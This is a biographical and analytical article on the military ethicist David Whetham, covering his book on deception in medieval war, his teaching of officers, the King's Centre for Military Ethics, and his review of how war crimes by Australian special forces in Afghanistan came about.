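# The career and work of David Whetham, military ethicist at King's College London

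## Education, early career and the book on medieval war

David Whetham is a British military ethicist, Professor of Ethics and the Military Profession at King's College London and director of the King's Centre for Military Ethics. Military ethics is the study and teaching of what members of armed forces should do, including when the law permits more than one course of action. Whetham has worked at King's since 2003 and teaches military ethics to officers at the UK staff college in Shrivenham. He wrote a review for Australia's inquiry into alleged war crimes in Afghanistan and advises the UK Ministry of Defence on artificial intelligence.

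Whetham's doctorate and his 2009 book deal with ambush, trickery and surprise in the Hundred Years War, fought between the English and French crowns from about 1337 to 1453. He came to teach officers partly because King's was already involved in staff education when he was a student there and needed paid work. The other reason was his interest in the rules that medieval knights fought by, even though they had no Geneva Conventions. In a 2018 interview for PLuS Alliance's *Fellow Spotlight*, a series run by a partnership of universities that includes King's, he said that as a philosopher he had always liked "the space where rules stop working, yet new rules start to apply".

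### Just war, law and the staff college

The just war tradition is the body of Western thought on when going to war is justified (*jus ad bellum*, the right to go to war) and how a war may rightly be fought (*jus in bello*, right conduct in war). Right conduct includes, for example, sparing non-combatants and showing mercy to prisoners. The philosopher Michael Walzer, in a passage that O'Driscoll quotes, notes that we call a war just or unjust, but also say that people are fighting it justly or unjustly. An army can therefore fight justly in an unjust war. Medieval thinkers cared mostly about the cause. Later writers drew three conditions for a just war from the canon lawyer Gratian, who compiled his manual in about 1140. Reviews in History lists these as a just cause, the formal sanction of a recognised authority and a proper intention, all of which concern the decision to go to war. The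 historian James Titterton notes in *Trickery and Deception in Medieval Warfare, c. 1000 – c. 1330* (2019) that theologians and canon lawyers before the fourteenth century said almost nothing about particular tactics.

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, is the set of international rules on conduct in war. States have written most of it into treaties, chiefly the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977. It binds each side equally, whoever started the war. Its distinction between ruses and perfidy is very close to Whetham's medieval subject. The first Additional Protocol allows ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false information, but it forbids killing, wounding or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting him to trust in a protection that the law gives and then betraying that trust. For example, a soldier may not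 wave a white flag and then open fire.

A staff college educates officers in mid-career, as they move from leading a single unit to planning operations, advising senior commanders and running headquarters. The Joint Services Command and Staff College at Shrivenham, part of the UK Defence Academy, takes officers from all three British services and from other countries. The King's Defence Studies Department is based there, so its academics teach students who often have more experience of war than their lecturers. Whetham traced the link between King's and military education back to the Duke of Wellington on The Forge's *Lives in Leadership Podcast*, a series from the Australian Defence College.

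### From philosophy to Shrivenham

Whetham took his first degree in philosophy at the London School of Economics and a master's in War Studies at King's. According to his profile at The Conversation, he then travelled for a time around the Great Lakes region of Africa before returning to King's for a doctorate. He told The Forge that military ethics hardly existed as a subject when he was an undergraduate in the 1990s. The Cold War was over, people were talking about the "end of history", and they thought it "pretty mad" to study the ethics of war at all. Then the wars in the Balkans began. In the same interview he describes his doctorate as one in military ethics, which is what he now takes the work to have been about, but the degree was formally in War Studies, as his published biographies state.

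Whetham had no funding, so he supported himself. He drove taxis for a long stretch, which he says taught him more about life than any other job he could imagine, and worked as a researcher for the BBC. He also went to Kosovo for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) to support the 2001 and 2002 elections, work that was much closer to his research. He says that seeing first-hand how things go wrong, and what other countries are willing to do to put them right, was formative.

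While still a doctoral student, Whetham got chances to help with teaching at Shrivenham, and eventually a job there. According to King's College London's profile *Professor David Whetham*, he joined the permanent staff in 2003, when ethics took up ninety minutes of the college's advanced course. He had not yet received his doctorate, which Brill, the publisher of his book, says was awarded by the University of London in 2005. The page *David Whetham* on AcademicInfluence, a website that aggregates publication lists, also gives 2005, so the date is fairly secure. It lists the title as "Unorthodox warfare in the Age of Chivalry", with a subtitle that gives the subject as surprise and deception in the Hundred Years War. Only AcademicInfluence gives this title, though it fits the later book closely.

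For about two years, Whetham taught serving officers while finishing his thesis on medieval war. He used the Defence Academy's ballistics laboratories to test the medieval longbow's range, accuracy and effect on body armour. He told the PLuS Alliance interviewer that the resulting article, in the journal of the Royal Armouries, still attracted references more than a decade later.

### The argument of *Just Wars and Moral Victories*

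Brill published Whetham's *Just Wars and Moral Victories* in 2009. Its subtitle refers to the "normative framework" of war in later medieval Europe, meaning the shared standards for how people ought to fight. According to Brill's summary, historians accept that medieval commanders were sophisticated and used surprise and deception widely, which is hard to reconcile with chivalry, the code of honour that knights professed. Dismissing the code as a "meaningless veneer" would make it hard to explain the many cases in which commanders gave up a military advantage by not surprising or deceiving the enemy when they could have.

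Whetham argues that chivalric war was a working system of rules whose purpose was to let the two sides reach a result both could accept. This might matter when, for example, two kings claim the same crown and no court stands above them. If they go to war, the winner wants the loser and the loser's nobles to accept the result as final. If he wins by means that everyone regards as foul, they have a reason to keep disputing the crown.

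Titterton describes a further part of Whetham's reasoning in order to attack it. In his account, Whetham holds that medieval people saw a pitched battle between kings as something like a judicial duel, the legal procedure in which two parties fought and God gave victory to the one in the right. A man could use any means he had in such a duel. Deception in battle was therefore not cheating, since trickery could hardly defeat God's judgment.

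Whetham presents his argument in five chapters between an introduction and a conclusion. One sets out the moral and metaphysical background, including the state of the just war tradition when the Hundred Years War began, and another treats war as a legal instrument. He then turns to the *Epitome of Military Science* by Vegetius, a late Roman writer whose manual medieval readers copied and translated for centuries. The next chapter covers Geoffroi de Charny, a French knight who died at the battle of Poitiers in 1356 and left both a *Book of Chivalry* and the *Demandes*, a set of questions about hard cases in jousts, tournaments and war. The last, "The Management of Chivalric Expectation", is on the chronicler Jean Froissart. A Book News notice describes this order as a move from the abstract towards the actual practice of surprise and deception. It is a sensible way to test whether chivalry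 forbade trickery. Vegetius advised commanders to prefer surprise and hunger to open battle, so his manual would have been an odd one for the knightly class to keep if chivalry had really forbidden such methods.

### An ambush and an appointment

The theology behind this is based on an ambush in the Book of Joshua, where God tells the Israelites to hide men behind the city of Ai and attack its defenders from the rear. Augustine, whose reasoning Titterton traces through later writers, had to explain how a just God could order a trick. He concluded that such a trick is not unjust, because once a person has undertaken a just war, it makes no difference to justice whether he wins in open battle or by ambush. Gratian repeated the passage nearly word for word.

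Thomas Aquinas, in the thirteenth century, saw that this was too generous, and he distinguished two ways of deceiving an enemy. He held that lying to the enemy or breaking a promise to him is always wrong, because certain laws of war hold even between enemies, but that hiding one's plans is permissible, as in an ambush. For the rule about promises, Aquinas relied on Ambrose, the fourth-century bishop of Milan, who wrote that if enemies have agreed on a place or a day for battle, it is unjust to arrive early.

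Ambrose's example is a simple case of a forgone advantage. If two armies agree to meet on a certain field on a certain day, this rule forbids a commander to march through the night before and take the high ground, even though he might well win the battle by doing so. Without the agreement, Aquinas would allow the same commander to march through the night, hide his men in a wood and attack at dawn. An observer who saw only the troop movements would think the commander inconsistent, because they wouldn't know that he had given his word in the first case. Whetham thinks historians need this sort of moral and legal context to make sense of medieval strategy, and in theory it neatly explains the apparent inconsistency.

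Titterton thinks it highly unlikely that many fighting men knew what Augustine or Aquinas had written about stratagems. If knights did keep appointments and truces to their own disadvantage, they must have learned to do so from custom, from each other, or from fear for their reputations. The book therefore depends most on its chapters on Charny and Froissart, who were both much closer to knightly life than any theologian.

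### Titterton's objections

Titterton wrote his thesis on the same subject in an earlier period. He counts Whetham among the few scholars who have devoted a whole work to medieval military deception. He grants that the book rests on a detailed study of later medieval theological and legal texts, but calls its conclusions "naïve, to say the least".

Titterton objects that Whetham took Honoré Bouvet's *The Tree of Battles*, a 1387 treatise on war and its laws, for a description of what happened, when Bouvet (Titterton spells him Bonet) was setting out what ought to happen. A book of ideals is weak evidence of how commanders behaved, but this one is rather good evidence of the standards by which people judged them, because Bouvet wrote in ordinary French for a broad readership and had great influence. He is therefore a fair source for the normative framework that Whetham's subtitle promises.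 To support the stronger claim that this framework guided real decisions, Whetham needs narratives of real campaigns, and Titterton criticises him for relying almost entirely on Froissart in modern translation. This objection is hard to answer, because medieval writers often marked the difference between a clever trick and a treacherous one by their choice of word, which a translation can easily obscure.

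Titterton also argues that the comparison with a judicial duel covers too little. Aristocrats of every rank fought private wars in which no crown was at stake, and they were just as likely as kings to use deception. Pitched battles were also not typical. Commanders generally thought them too risky and preferred raiding, devastation and the capture of strongholds, which he says Whetham's theory does little to explain. No reply based on royal duels seems able to answer the point about private war, because if minor lords laid ambushes without shame, something other than God's verdict between kings must have made ambushes respectable. The point about battles is less settled. Titterton cites two historians, Stephen Morillo and Clifford Rogers, who argued in 2002 that medieval commanders sought battle more often than the prevailing view allows, and a rebuttal by John Gillingham two years later.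 Titterton's evidence also stops at about 1320, before the Hundred Years War began, because he thinks warfare changed in the fourteenth century.

### Rules or veneer

Titterton and Whetham are closer on the largest question than the tone suggests. Titterton reports that historians no longer dismiss chivalry as vanity or a glamorous cover for the ugliness of war. They now see it as a set of values that reflected how aristocrats lived and also pressed them to behave better. Few specialists still defend the veneer theory that Whetham set out to refute.

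The best test of it comes from Titterton's later research. For *Deception in Medieval Warfare* (2022), he catalogued 427 deceptions from chronicles of about 1000 to 1320. Olshanetsky (2024) gives the breakdown in the review *James Titterton. Deception in Medieval Warfare*. Ambushes account for 135 and attacks by night or at dawn for 79, which together make half the total. There are also 57 disguises, 39 feigned flights, and 25 cases involving oaths and truces. Chroniclers treated surprise and ambush as an ordinary part of war, even as the sign of a capable commander, but they condemned revolt and the breaking of oaths. This looks much more like a rule than a veneer, and it roughly matches Aquinas's view that deception is wrong when it breaks a promise.

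Other parts of the same evidence support the sceptic. Chroniclers changed their language depending on who had played the trick, and could praise a warrior's cunning while condemning an enemy for much the same thing. Titterton's thesis gives an example from 1214, when King John of England was besieging the French-held castle of Roche-au-Moine. One of John's crossbowmen used to walk in front of the walls and shoot at the garrison while a servant carried a large shield in front of him. A crossbowman inside tied a rope to a bolt, shot it into the shield and pulled. The servant fell into the ditch, leaving his master exposed. William the Breton, who tells the story, called it an admirable new trick that nobody should reproach between enemies, and quoted a line of Virgil in support. But William was chaplain to the king of France, and we can't know whether he would have admired the same trick from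 John's side.

Such partisanship weakens the chronicles as evidence of what commanders felt bound to do. But the rules still had some force, because an accusation of treachery only damages an enemy if the audience already thinks treachery is wrong. William's eagerness to excuse the trick also suggests this. Titterton detects some unease in passages like this one, and William would not have needed to invoke Virgil if he had seen no standard to meet.

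Whetham's more ambitious claim, that the rules produced results both sides could accept, is harder to establish, and the Hundred Years War is a difficult test of it. The English won at Poitiers in 1356 and captured the French king. Four years later the French agreed to the Treaty of Brétigny and gave up a great deal of territory, much as the theory would predict, but by 1369 England and France were at war again.

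## Teaching ethics to officers, the King's centre and Euro-ISME

When Whetham began helping at Shrivenham in the early 2000s, ethics on the Advanced Command and Staff Course consisted of a 45-minute lecture on the just war tradition and a 45-minute discussion of whether ethics still applied to the kind of war officers would see in the new century. He recalls this in *Professor David Whetham (Part 1)*, a November 2025 interview with The Forge. Ethics is now a core requirement and takes up several weeks. Whetham delivers or coordinates the teaching for 2,000 to 3,000 British and foreign officers a year, some of whom his colleagues teach.

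He thinks students drove much of this growth. Before 2001 their experience was mostly of peacekeeping, counter-insurgency or Northern Ireland. After the September 11 attacks, more and more of them came to the course from deployments and wanted help making sense of what had happened there. His interviewer, Brigadier John Fenwick, remembered the same demand on Australian courses. King's College London's *Saving Lives thorough Military Ethics Education*, a case study for the 2021 national assessment of university research, instead credits King's researchers with raising the subject's profile and reshaping military curricula. Both accounts may be partly true, but the university had an incentive to claim credit in such a document, and Whetham had no obvious reason to give that credit to the students.

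### Education and training

In *Why Does Ethics Matter for the Military?*, Whetham argues that officers need ethics as well as the law of armed conflict, which armed forces already have to teach every year. The law is sometimes unclear in a particular operation, he says, and even clear law often leaves several courses open. For example, a patrol commander may be legally free to fire at a gunman in a house, despite some risk to the family next door. If he is also free to pull back, he has to decide which to do on other grounds than the law.

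This is why Whetham wants education as well as training. He defines training as teaching people what to do in a specific situation, and education as equipping them to act well in any situation, including one nobody has rehearsed. He repeats these definitions almost word for word in *Military Ethics Education* (2023).

In practice he relies on training more than this suggests. The same paper recommends a sequence from the Canadian military psychologist Deanna Messervey. Soldiers first learn the main lessons, such as how a crowd affects judgement, in calm conditions. They then face simulated shock and surprise, and finally practise intervening in staged misconduct. In The Forge's *Professor David Whetham (Part 2)*, he describes a similar tool that Sandhurst, the British Army's officer academy, was developing with his help. A young officer responds to a staged problem and very soon afterwards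 discusses the decision with someone who knows the exercise and, ideally, has been on operations.

Whetham calls some of these problems ethical challenges, which have a right answer that the officer must work out. Others are dilemmas, in which two commitments conflict and the officer has to break one. He wants officers to have done the thinking beforehand, so that a good response is almost "muscle memory", because he doesn't expect anyone to go through a checklist under fire. But that is very close to his own definition of training, so the distinction is more useful as a warning against stopping at drills than as a choice between two methods.

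### Civilians, strategy and moral injury

Whetham claims that ethics teaching protects civilians, the strategic standing of the armed forces and the mental health of soldiers. As evidence that it protects civilians, he cites a 2011 study in *The Lancet* by Christopher Warner and colleagues of a US infantry brigade in Iraq. Midway through a fifteen-month combat tour, the brigade's leaders showed their soldiers film clips and led discussions of the choices on screen. Soldiers later reported less unethical conduct, and more willingness to report it, than a random sample from the same brigade had before the training. This is encouraging, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effect of other changes over those months, such as a change in the fighting.

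Whetham rejects the idea that rules put an army at a disadvantage against an enemy who ignores them. He asked The Forge's listeners for specific cases in which abandoning the rules had better served a political objective. He also distinguished ending a conflict, when the other side stops shooting, from resolving it, when the other side no longer wants to shoot. He made recognisably the same argument in his book on medieval war, in which restraint helped to produce a result the loser could accept. He sums up military ethics in Nelson's phrase "victory with humanity".

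Some cases are harder than Whetham allows. The Sri Lankan army destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009 in a campaign that killed very many civilians, and the insurgency has not returned. Whetham could reply that the political grievance behind it remains, but the government achieved its main war aim.

His argument about soldiers' mental health depends on the concept of moral injury, a lasting psychological harm caused by a serious breach of what a person believes is right. He takes his definition from the American psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who used the term for cases where someone in legitimate authority betrays what is right in a high-stakes situation. Researchers distinguish moral injury from post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), though the two can occur together. Whetham also applies the term to soldiers who did what they were told was right and later came to think it wasn't, or whose actions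 were "lawful but awful".

His main example is a fourteen-year-old with an AK-47 who is about to kill a soldier's teammates or some civilians. The soldier may have to shoot the child. Whetham thinks this would be the correct decision, but that the soldier may still wake at three in the morning and see it again. Shay's definition doesn't obviously cover this, because any betrayal of the soldier came earlier. Whetham says military planners often leave child soldiers out of pre-deployment exercises because they fear headlines about troops training to kill children, and he calls this "professionally negligent".

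He argues that soldiers who have thought about such a case beforehand are sometimes better able to refuse a wrong order, and more often better able to live with a necessary act. The second claim is plausible, but he offers much less evidence for it than for the effect on conduct. His 2023 paper mentions evidence that uncertainty about rules can contribute to PTSD, and concludes only that military ethics "appears to have a role".

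### Rules in an emergency

Whetham gave his fullest public treatment of hard cases in the *2023 Grey Oration*, a lecture at the Australian Defence College in memory of the historian Jeffrey Grey. He asked whether an emergency can suspend the rules, using the example of Jack Bauer, the counter-terrorism agent who tortures suspects in the television series *24*.

Walzer holds that a state may override the rights of innocent people in a "supreme emergency", when its people face imminent enslavement or massacre and it has no other means of defence. He accepts only one example, Britain between 1940 and 1942. Whetham explains that Churchill's government thought it had to bomb German cities because its bombers could survive only at night and, according to a 1941 report, only one raid in three came within five miles of its target. A city was the smallest thing they could realistically hit. Whetham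 says that "maybe it needed to be done" but that the British were perhaps ashamed of it, and notes that Bomber Command had no memorial until 2012. He leaves the question open, and is less certain here than in his later challenge to The Forge's listeners.

Whetham is much firmer about torture. In the "ticking bomb" story, interrogators torture one man to find a bomb that will kill hundreds. For this to happen in reality, they must know that an attack is imminent but not where the bomb is, and they must hold someone who does know. Torture must also make him give accurate information in time for them to act on it. Whetham thinks these conditions are very unlikely to occur together, and that teaching the case routinely would make an exception look normal.

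The American lawyer Alan Dershowitz argued after September 11 that officials would torture in such cases anyway, so judges should regulate it by issuing warrants. Whetham replies that a state would then need professional torturers and doctors and psychologists willing to assist them, and that the medical professions would rightly refuse. This is a strong objection to the policy, though it doesn't answer Dershowitz's premise that the torture will happen regardless.

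Whetham reaches a similar conclusion about elite units in *The Ethics of Special Ops* (2023), written with the philosopher Deane-Peter Baker and Roger Herbert, a retired US Navy SEAL. They argue that special forces face unusually hard choices but have no special rules. Whetham compares their position to that of a medic who must decide who receives the last unit of blood plasma. The situation is extraordinary, but the medic applies the same principles as any other doctor.

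### The Centre and its playing cards

King's set up the King's Centre for Military Ethics in 2015. Whetham (2017) explains in *King's Centre for Military Ethics* that there were too few specialists to teach all the armed forces that wanted the subject, so the Centre would produce material that others could use without specialists. Its online courses are free, and any military college may include them in its own teaching. In the first module, "Armouring Against Atrocity", experienced military practitioners teach how to keep moral standards in extreme situations. The Romanian staff college at Brasov was the first military institution to adopt the material. In Colombia, King's staff supplied an eighteen-part curriculum in Spanish and ran a two-week workshop for local teachers in 2018.

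The Centre also wanted to reach soldiers of every rank, since junior soldiers often make the hardest decisions but few armies taught ethics to anyone except officers. It produced a pack of 52 playing cards, each with a question and a code that links to a web page with prompts and guidance, so a group can discuss the question in barracks or on a firing range without a lecturer.

The three of clubs, for example, has a question about what a soldier should do when given an order they believe is illegal. The King's Centre for Military Ethics asks players to consider whether the order is obviously illegal and whether the person giving it understands that. If a sergeant tells a soldier to beat a prisoner, the order is obviously illegal, so the soldier must refuse and should tell the sergeant why. A soldier who obeys cannot use the order as a defence.

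If the sergeant orders the soldier to fire at a building that the soldier thinks might be a clinic, the rule about clearly illegal orders no longer settles the matter, because the sergeant may know something the soldier doesn't. The guidance refers players to the six of clubs, where the Centre distinguishes constructive dissent, which tries to correct a mistake, from dissension, which undermines a policy or a leader. So the soldier should raise the doubt if there is time. If the order is lawful but seems unjust, the Centre's guidance on the two of clubs is that soldiers are normally expected to obey, though a good leader should listen to them. None of the three cards settles what the soldier should do if the sergeant listens and then repeats a doubtful order, and that question is probably the most useful one for the group to argue about.

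Whetham recommends "reasonable challenge", an idea the UK Ministry of Defence took up after the Chilcot Inquiry into the Iraq War. He puts much of the responsibility on the leader being challenged, who must treat a properly made objection as an attempt to improve the plan and not as a personal insult. Otherwise, he says, nobody will risk speaking up.

The Centre has since made a second pack for military doctors and nurses, and an online tool on AI ethics. It also made an app version of the original pack with Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. In 2022 it translated its material into Ukrainian and, with two partners, paid for 500 packs for Ukrainian troops training in Britain. Psychologists supporting Ukrainian front-line troops later used the cards.

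### Users and conduct

Whetham gave his inaugural lecture as a professor, "A Philosopher Abroad", on 20 June 2019. He began with the paradox that deliberately killing someone is the worst crime in ordinary society, yet soldiers are rewarded for it in war. He ended by saying that he researches military ethics "because it works". King's College London reported in *Professor David Whetham delivers an ethical Inaugural Lecture* (2019) that 10,987 people in 146 countries had completed the Centre's online training.

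By October 2020, according to the research assessment case study, the courses had nearly 30,000 users in 162 countries, and the Centre had distributed more than 5,000 packs of cards. Whetham reports over 53,000 users in 178 countries by July 2023. The later figures don't show how many users finished a course. Users had watched an average of just over two hours of video each by 2020, and less than two by 2023. The courses had a wide reach for a small university centre, but gave most users only a short introduction.

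The case study goes much further and claims that the work has saved lives. Its evidence is mainly the number of users, testimonials and course feedback. The Colombian War College collected anonymous feedback from 461 officers, of whom 96.3% said the course had helped them professionally and 94.9% said it had benefited their family life. The second figure makes the first less impressive, because it suggests that the officers approved of the course in general. The claim about lives relies heavily on a letter from Brigadier Toby Rowland, who helped the Afghan army to develop field surgery. He wrote that one of Whetham's books had given him "invaluable food for thought" and helped to shape his work, and that the surgery went on to save many lives. The book may well have helped him, but the letter can't show how many of those patients would have died without it.

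Whetham is more careful in his 2023 paper. Asked whether military ethics teaching works, he answers "In short – yes", mainly because of the brigade study in Iraq, but he admits that it is hard to show that teaching changes behaviour as well as attitudes, especially during combat. For the Centre's own material he offers further feedback, such as the 881 of 945 Colombian soldiers who found the cards useful. Nobody appears to have compared the conduct of units that used the cards with that of similar units that didn't. Pluis, Oomen and colleagues (2026), in *Military Ethics Education For Technology-Immersed Battlefields*, write that the effectiveness of ethics education remains unclear in the Dutch armed forces too.

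### Euro-ISME

Whetham also helped to found Euro-ISME, the European Chapter of the International Society for Military Ethics, with Henri Hude and Manfred Rosenberger. He told The Forge that European countries were building the same capability and competing for the same people to discuss the same issues, so it made sense to work together. The network held its first conference in Paris in 2011 and has helped the Centre to translate its cards.

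Most of those who attend its yearly conference are in the armed forces or work directly with them. Whetham values their presence because they quickly point out when an academic is talking rubbish. He says an academic can work alone on the ethics of long-range weapons, or can talk to someone who has fired a Storm Shadow cruise missile "in anger".

At the 2025 conference in Madrid, Whetham was most interested in the governance of AI and in civil-military relations, which he said would be the theme of the 2026 conference in Amsterdam. He thinks populism and polarisation make it urgent for officers to understand whom they serve. He believes their oath is to something larger than a president or prime minister. He therefore considers it fairly unproblematic to use troops to support the whole country, as in disaster relief, but thinks their use becomes harder to justify as a government turns them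 against part of its own society.

### The edited books

Several of Whetham's edited books develop questions from his teaching. *When Soldiers Say No* (2014), with Andrea Ellner and Paul Robinson, is about selective conscientious objection, in which a soldier refuses to fight in a particular war without rejecting all war. The difficulty is that soldiers rarely know everything behind a government's decision. The King's Centre for Military Ethics suggests in its guidance on the jack of hearts that soldiers are better placed to question tactical decisions than the justice of the war.

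Whetham edited *Making the Military Moral* (2017), a book about military ethics education, with Don Carrick and James Connelly. His essay on why law is not enough comes from his chapter in it. *Military Virtues* (2019), edited with Michael Skerker and Carrick, offers guidance on qualities such as courage, integrity and loyalty for people at each stage of a military career. He and Skerker also edited *Cyber Warfare Ethics* (2021). The principles of the just war tradition are hard to apply to cyber warfare because they assume killing and physical destruction, and a cyberattack can do serious harm without either.

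### Allies with different standards

The staff course brings together officers of more than fifty nationalities, many of whom will later serve in coalitions. In a 2008 article for the *Journal of Military Ethics*, Whetham addressed ethical relativism among allies. Relativists argue that cultures have different moral codes and none is objectively correct, so an officer has no standing to judge an ally by his own code.

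Whetham replies in his 2023 paper that people exaggerate the disagreement. Professional soldiers share a core of values, which he compares to the philosopher John Rawls's "overlapping consensus", and every state has ratified the Geneva Conventions. The remaining differences are mostly narrow, such as whether soldiers may use lethal force to defend property. To solve the practical problem, Whetham only needs standards that allied officers already accept, so that one officer can hold another to them. He doesn't need to refute relativists, who could say that wide agreement is still only a shared custom.

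An officer must also decide when to object. The nine of spades, for which the Centre cites the 2008 article, concerns an ally that isn't doing its share. The officer should ask whether the matter is serious enough to justify action, and whether the "right" action is also the "best" one given its effect on the coalition. Sometimes an ally's political value outweighs anything it could add militarily, and sometimes the officer is the wrong person to raise the matter.

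This advice is sensible when an ally is lazy, but it would be dangerous if a local commander were abusing children, because weighing the consequences in the same way could persuade an officer to keep quiet for the sake of the alliance. In the Grey Oration, Whetham said that governments must give policy and guidance to troops who have to work with war criminals or child abusers. He is right to put the responsibility on those who chose the partner, but a soldier without guidance still has to decide what to do when he encounters abuse. The shared professional values clearly forbid him to take part, but it is less clear when they require him to intervene.

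### Posts since 2003

According to one unsourced account, Whetham became a professor at King's in 2018. This is plausible, since he still signed himself "Dr" in January 2017 and gave his inaugural lecture in June 2019. King's lists his visiting fellowships at the US Naval Academy, the Australian Defence College and the University of Glasgow, and a British Academy fellowship in 2017–18. He was the Australian college's Jeffrey Grey Distinguished Visiting Fellow in 2023 and has been a visiting professorial fellow at the University of New South Wales.

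As of January 2026 he also sat on ethics panels for the UK's Defence Medical Services, the Ministry of Defence's work on AI and the Australian Defence Force, among others. He reportedly became honorary colonel of the Royal Military Police's reserve in April 2025, though King's doesn't mention this in his profile.

In September 2025, according to APPG AI's *AI in Military and Defence* (2025), Whetham told a cross-party group of British parliamentarians that he had "just taken over" as academic director at the Royal College of Defence Studies, which teaches more senior officers and officials than the staff college does. King's had not added the post to his profile by January 2026. The King's Centre for Military Ethics still listed him as its director in November 2025. In August 2026 King's announced that the Defence Academy had extended its academic contracts with the university, so he probably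 still holds his professorship and the directorship of the Centre in late 2026. He may also still be academic director at the Royal College, but that is less certain.

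## The Australian inquiry into war crimes allegations in Afghanistan

In March 2016 the head of the Australian Army asked the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force (IGADF), an independent official, to look into rumours that special forces had committed war crimes in Afghanistan. The Inspector-General gave the task to Paul Brereton, a judge and army reserve major general, whose team interviewed 423 witnesses over more than four years. In IGADF's *Afghanistan Inquiry Report* (2020), usually called the Brereton Report, he found credible information that members of the Special Operations Task Group had unlawfully killed 39 people in 23 incidents and cruelly treated two more. "Credible information" means roughly that there are reasonable grounds to suppose a crime took place, so the 39 killings were not proven murders. The incidents involved 25 current or former personnel as principals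 or accessories. None of the killings was a disputable decision in the heat of battle, and most of the dead were already prisoners. Brereton recommended that police investigate 19 people.

The Inspector-General appointed Whetham as an assistant in 2020 so that he could contribute to the inquiry. Brereton asked him why Australian personnel knowingly committed murder between 2007 and 2014, why apparently nobody reported it, and whether senior commanders, if they didn't know, could or should have known. Whetham answered in a 28-page review of leadership and ethics in Special Operations Command, dated July 2020, which Brereton annexed to his report.

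Whetham worked mainly from the inquiry's interview transcripts and from a study by the sociologist Samantha Crompvoets, who had recorded the rumours in early 2016. Some of this material was hearsay. He thought the accounts supported one another well enough for reliable conclusions, but acknowledged that they did not include the perspectives of the victims or their families. Many redactions in the published text make it hard to check how he used particular witnesses' testimony.

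### Bad apples and poor training

Whetham first considered the simplest explanation, that a few "bad apples" committed all the crimes. Research links psychopathic and antisocial traits with atrocities, and he couldn't tell whether special forces selection removes people with these traits or concentrates them. But he saw no sign that conduct had been as bad in 2007 as it later became, and bad character alone can't explain such a decline.

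Poor training doesn't explain it either. Officers received most of the ethics education, although corporals and sergeants make many of the life-and-death decisions in special forces, and some soldiers found their briefings on the rules of engagement confusing. These problems might explain a wrong split-second decision, but not the shooting of a handcuffed prisoner, which nobody in the accounts claimed to think was legal.

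Whetham therefore used a 1980 study by H. G. Grasmick and D. E. Green, who found that three things keep people from breaking the law: their own belief in the rule, the disapproval of others and the fear of punishment. He argues that all three had weakened in the task group.

### How misconduct became normal

A unit's command climate is what its members think their leaders expect, tolerate and punish. The clearest example of a failing climate in Whetham's review is the use of "throwdowns", weapons or radios that soldiers planted on Afghans.

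In Whetham's account, the misconduct began with a policy that soldiers thought senseless and called "catch and release". The coalition soon freed detainees unless it had clear evidence of a serious crime or thought them important enough to hold. Soldiers who had risked their lives to capture a man might have to fight him again. If they planted a grenade on him, he would stay in custody longer. They could tell themselves that they were fixing a broken system, and many of their comrades agreed.

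New arrivals then saw that experienced men carried throwdowns and that officers didn't ask about them. The task group was already used to ignoring rules. It ran an unauthorised pub, the Fat Lady's Arms, on a base that was supposed to be dry, and got supplies for it through the official supply system. Because the command was small, the same people kept returning to Afghanistan and brought their habits with them.

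Throwdowns also made it easy to disguise a killing. If soldiers shot an unarmed man, they could put a radio beside him and report that he had been passing information to insurgents. Staff and legal officers helped to polish the reports, which described a man who had run away as "tactically manoeuvring". Some patrols kept score of their kills, and Whetham links the deaths of two prisoners to a wish to raise a tally from 18 to 20. By the time some patrol commanders were ordering new soldiers to shoot a prisoner as their first kill, their patrols already knew how to make such a killing look lawful.

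Brereton gives a slightly different origin. He thinks soldiers probably first used throwdowns to avoid awkward questions when a man they had lawfully shot dead turned out to be unarmed. The practice may have had both origins, and in either case a smaller dishonesty made a much worse one easier.

The fear of punishment had weakened because the junior officers in charge of several patrols usually watched from a distance, for sound tactical reasons, and couldn't see what happened inside a compound. Patrol commanders also had far more prestige than these officers. Whetham describes one troop commander who wouldn't let his soldiers fire on suspected spotters. The soldiers apparently called him unworkable, and some people thought his superiors didn't support him. That deployment had no reported incidents. A single case proves little, but it suggests that a junior officer could make a difference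 if he was willing to accept the personal consequences.

### What leaders can do

Whetham (2021), in *What Senior Leaders in Defence Should Know about Ethics*, advises commanders to inspect the things they care about, because people soon stop noticing a standard that nobody checks. Commanders should also keep punishments proportionate, since soldiers cover for one another when trivial offences bring harsh penalties, and avoid setting targets that people can meet only by lying. His example is a 2002 US Army War College report, which found that units had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Everybody lied about it and knew that the others were lying too.

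He thinks taking rest seriously is probably the most effective thing a leader can do. In one Norwegian experiment, extremely tired military students who expected to shoot at dummies found real people in front of them. The organisers had disabled the rifles, but 59% of the students obeyed the order to fire. These were exhausted people following an order in confusion, though, and fatigue explains the deliberate execution of a prisoner much less well.

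The paper also draws on the "Marine A" case. In September 2011 Alexander Blackman, a Royal Marines sergeant, shot a wounded insurgent in Helmand. A court martial convicted him of murder, and in 2017 appeal judges reduced the conviction to manslaughter because of his mental condition at the time. According to *Afghanistan*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, the Ministry of Defence was keen to present the killing as an isolated incident. Whetham is more interested in the conditions around it. Blackman's post received no pastoral visits, presumably because the journey was too dangerous, and he had no network of peers to support him. An internal review, Op Telemeter, found that he and his men had become morally disengaged, meaning they had persuaded themselves that wrong acts were not really wrong.

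Whetham's main remedy for silence is "reasonable challenge", which he discussed again in his 2025 interview for The Forge's *Lives in Leadership*. The Chilcot Inquiry found in 2016 that officials and ministers fell into groupthink and left false assumptions unquestioned. The ministry now teaches reasonable challenge in courses at each promotion stage. Whetham also likes the Op Telemeter advice that a loyal soldier challenges a comrade who is about to make a mistake and doesn't cover up for him afterwards.

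This should work well with a commander who wants to act lawfully but has missed something. It is much less useful to a trooper whose patrol commander tells him to shoot a prisoner, because the man he has to challenge is the offender and can end his career. In that case, the confidential reporting line outside the chain of command that Brereton recommended is a better safeguard.

### Three recommendations

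Whetham adapted his three recommendations from *War Crimes: Causes, Excuses, and Blame*, a 2019 book by Matthew Talbert and Jessica Wolfendale. First, everyone in Special Operations Command should learn what causes war crimes. Its own soldiers should teach this, and outsiders should review the teaching as "critical friends". Members should also record candid accounts of how standards slipped. Whetham wanted Australian examples so that soldiers would understand that they too could commit such crimes. Second, people of every rank should routinely discuss ethics. Third, there should be real accountability for individuals and for the organisation that made their failures possible.

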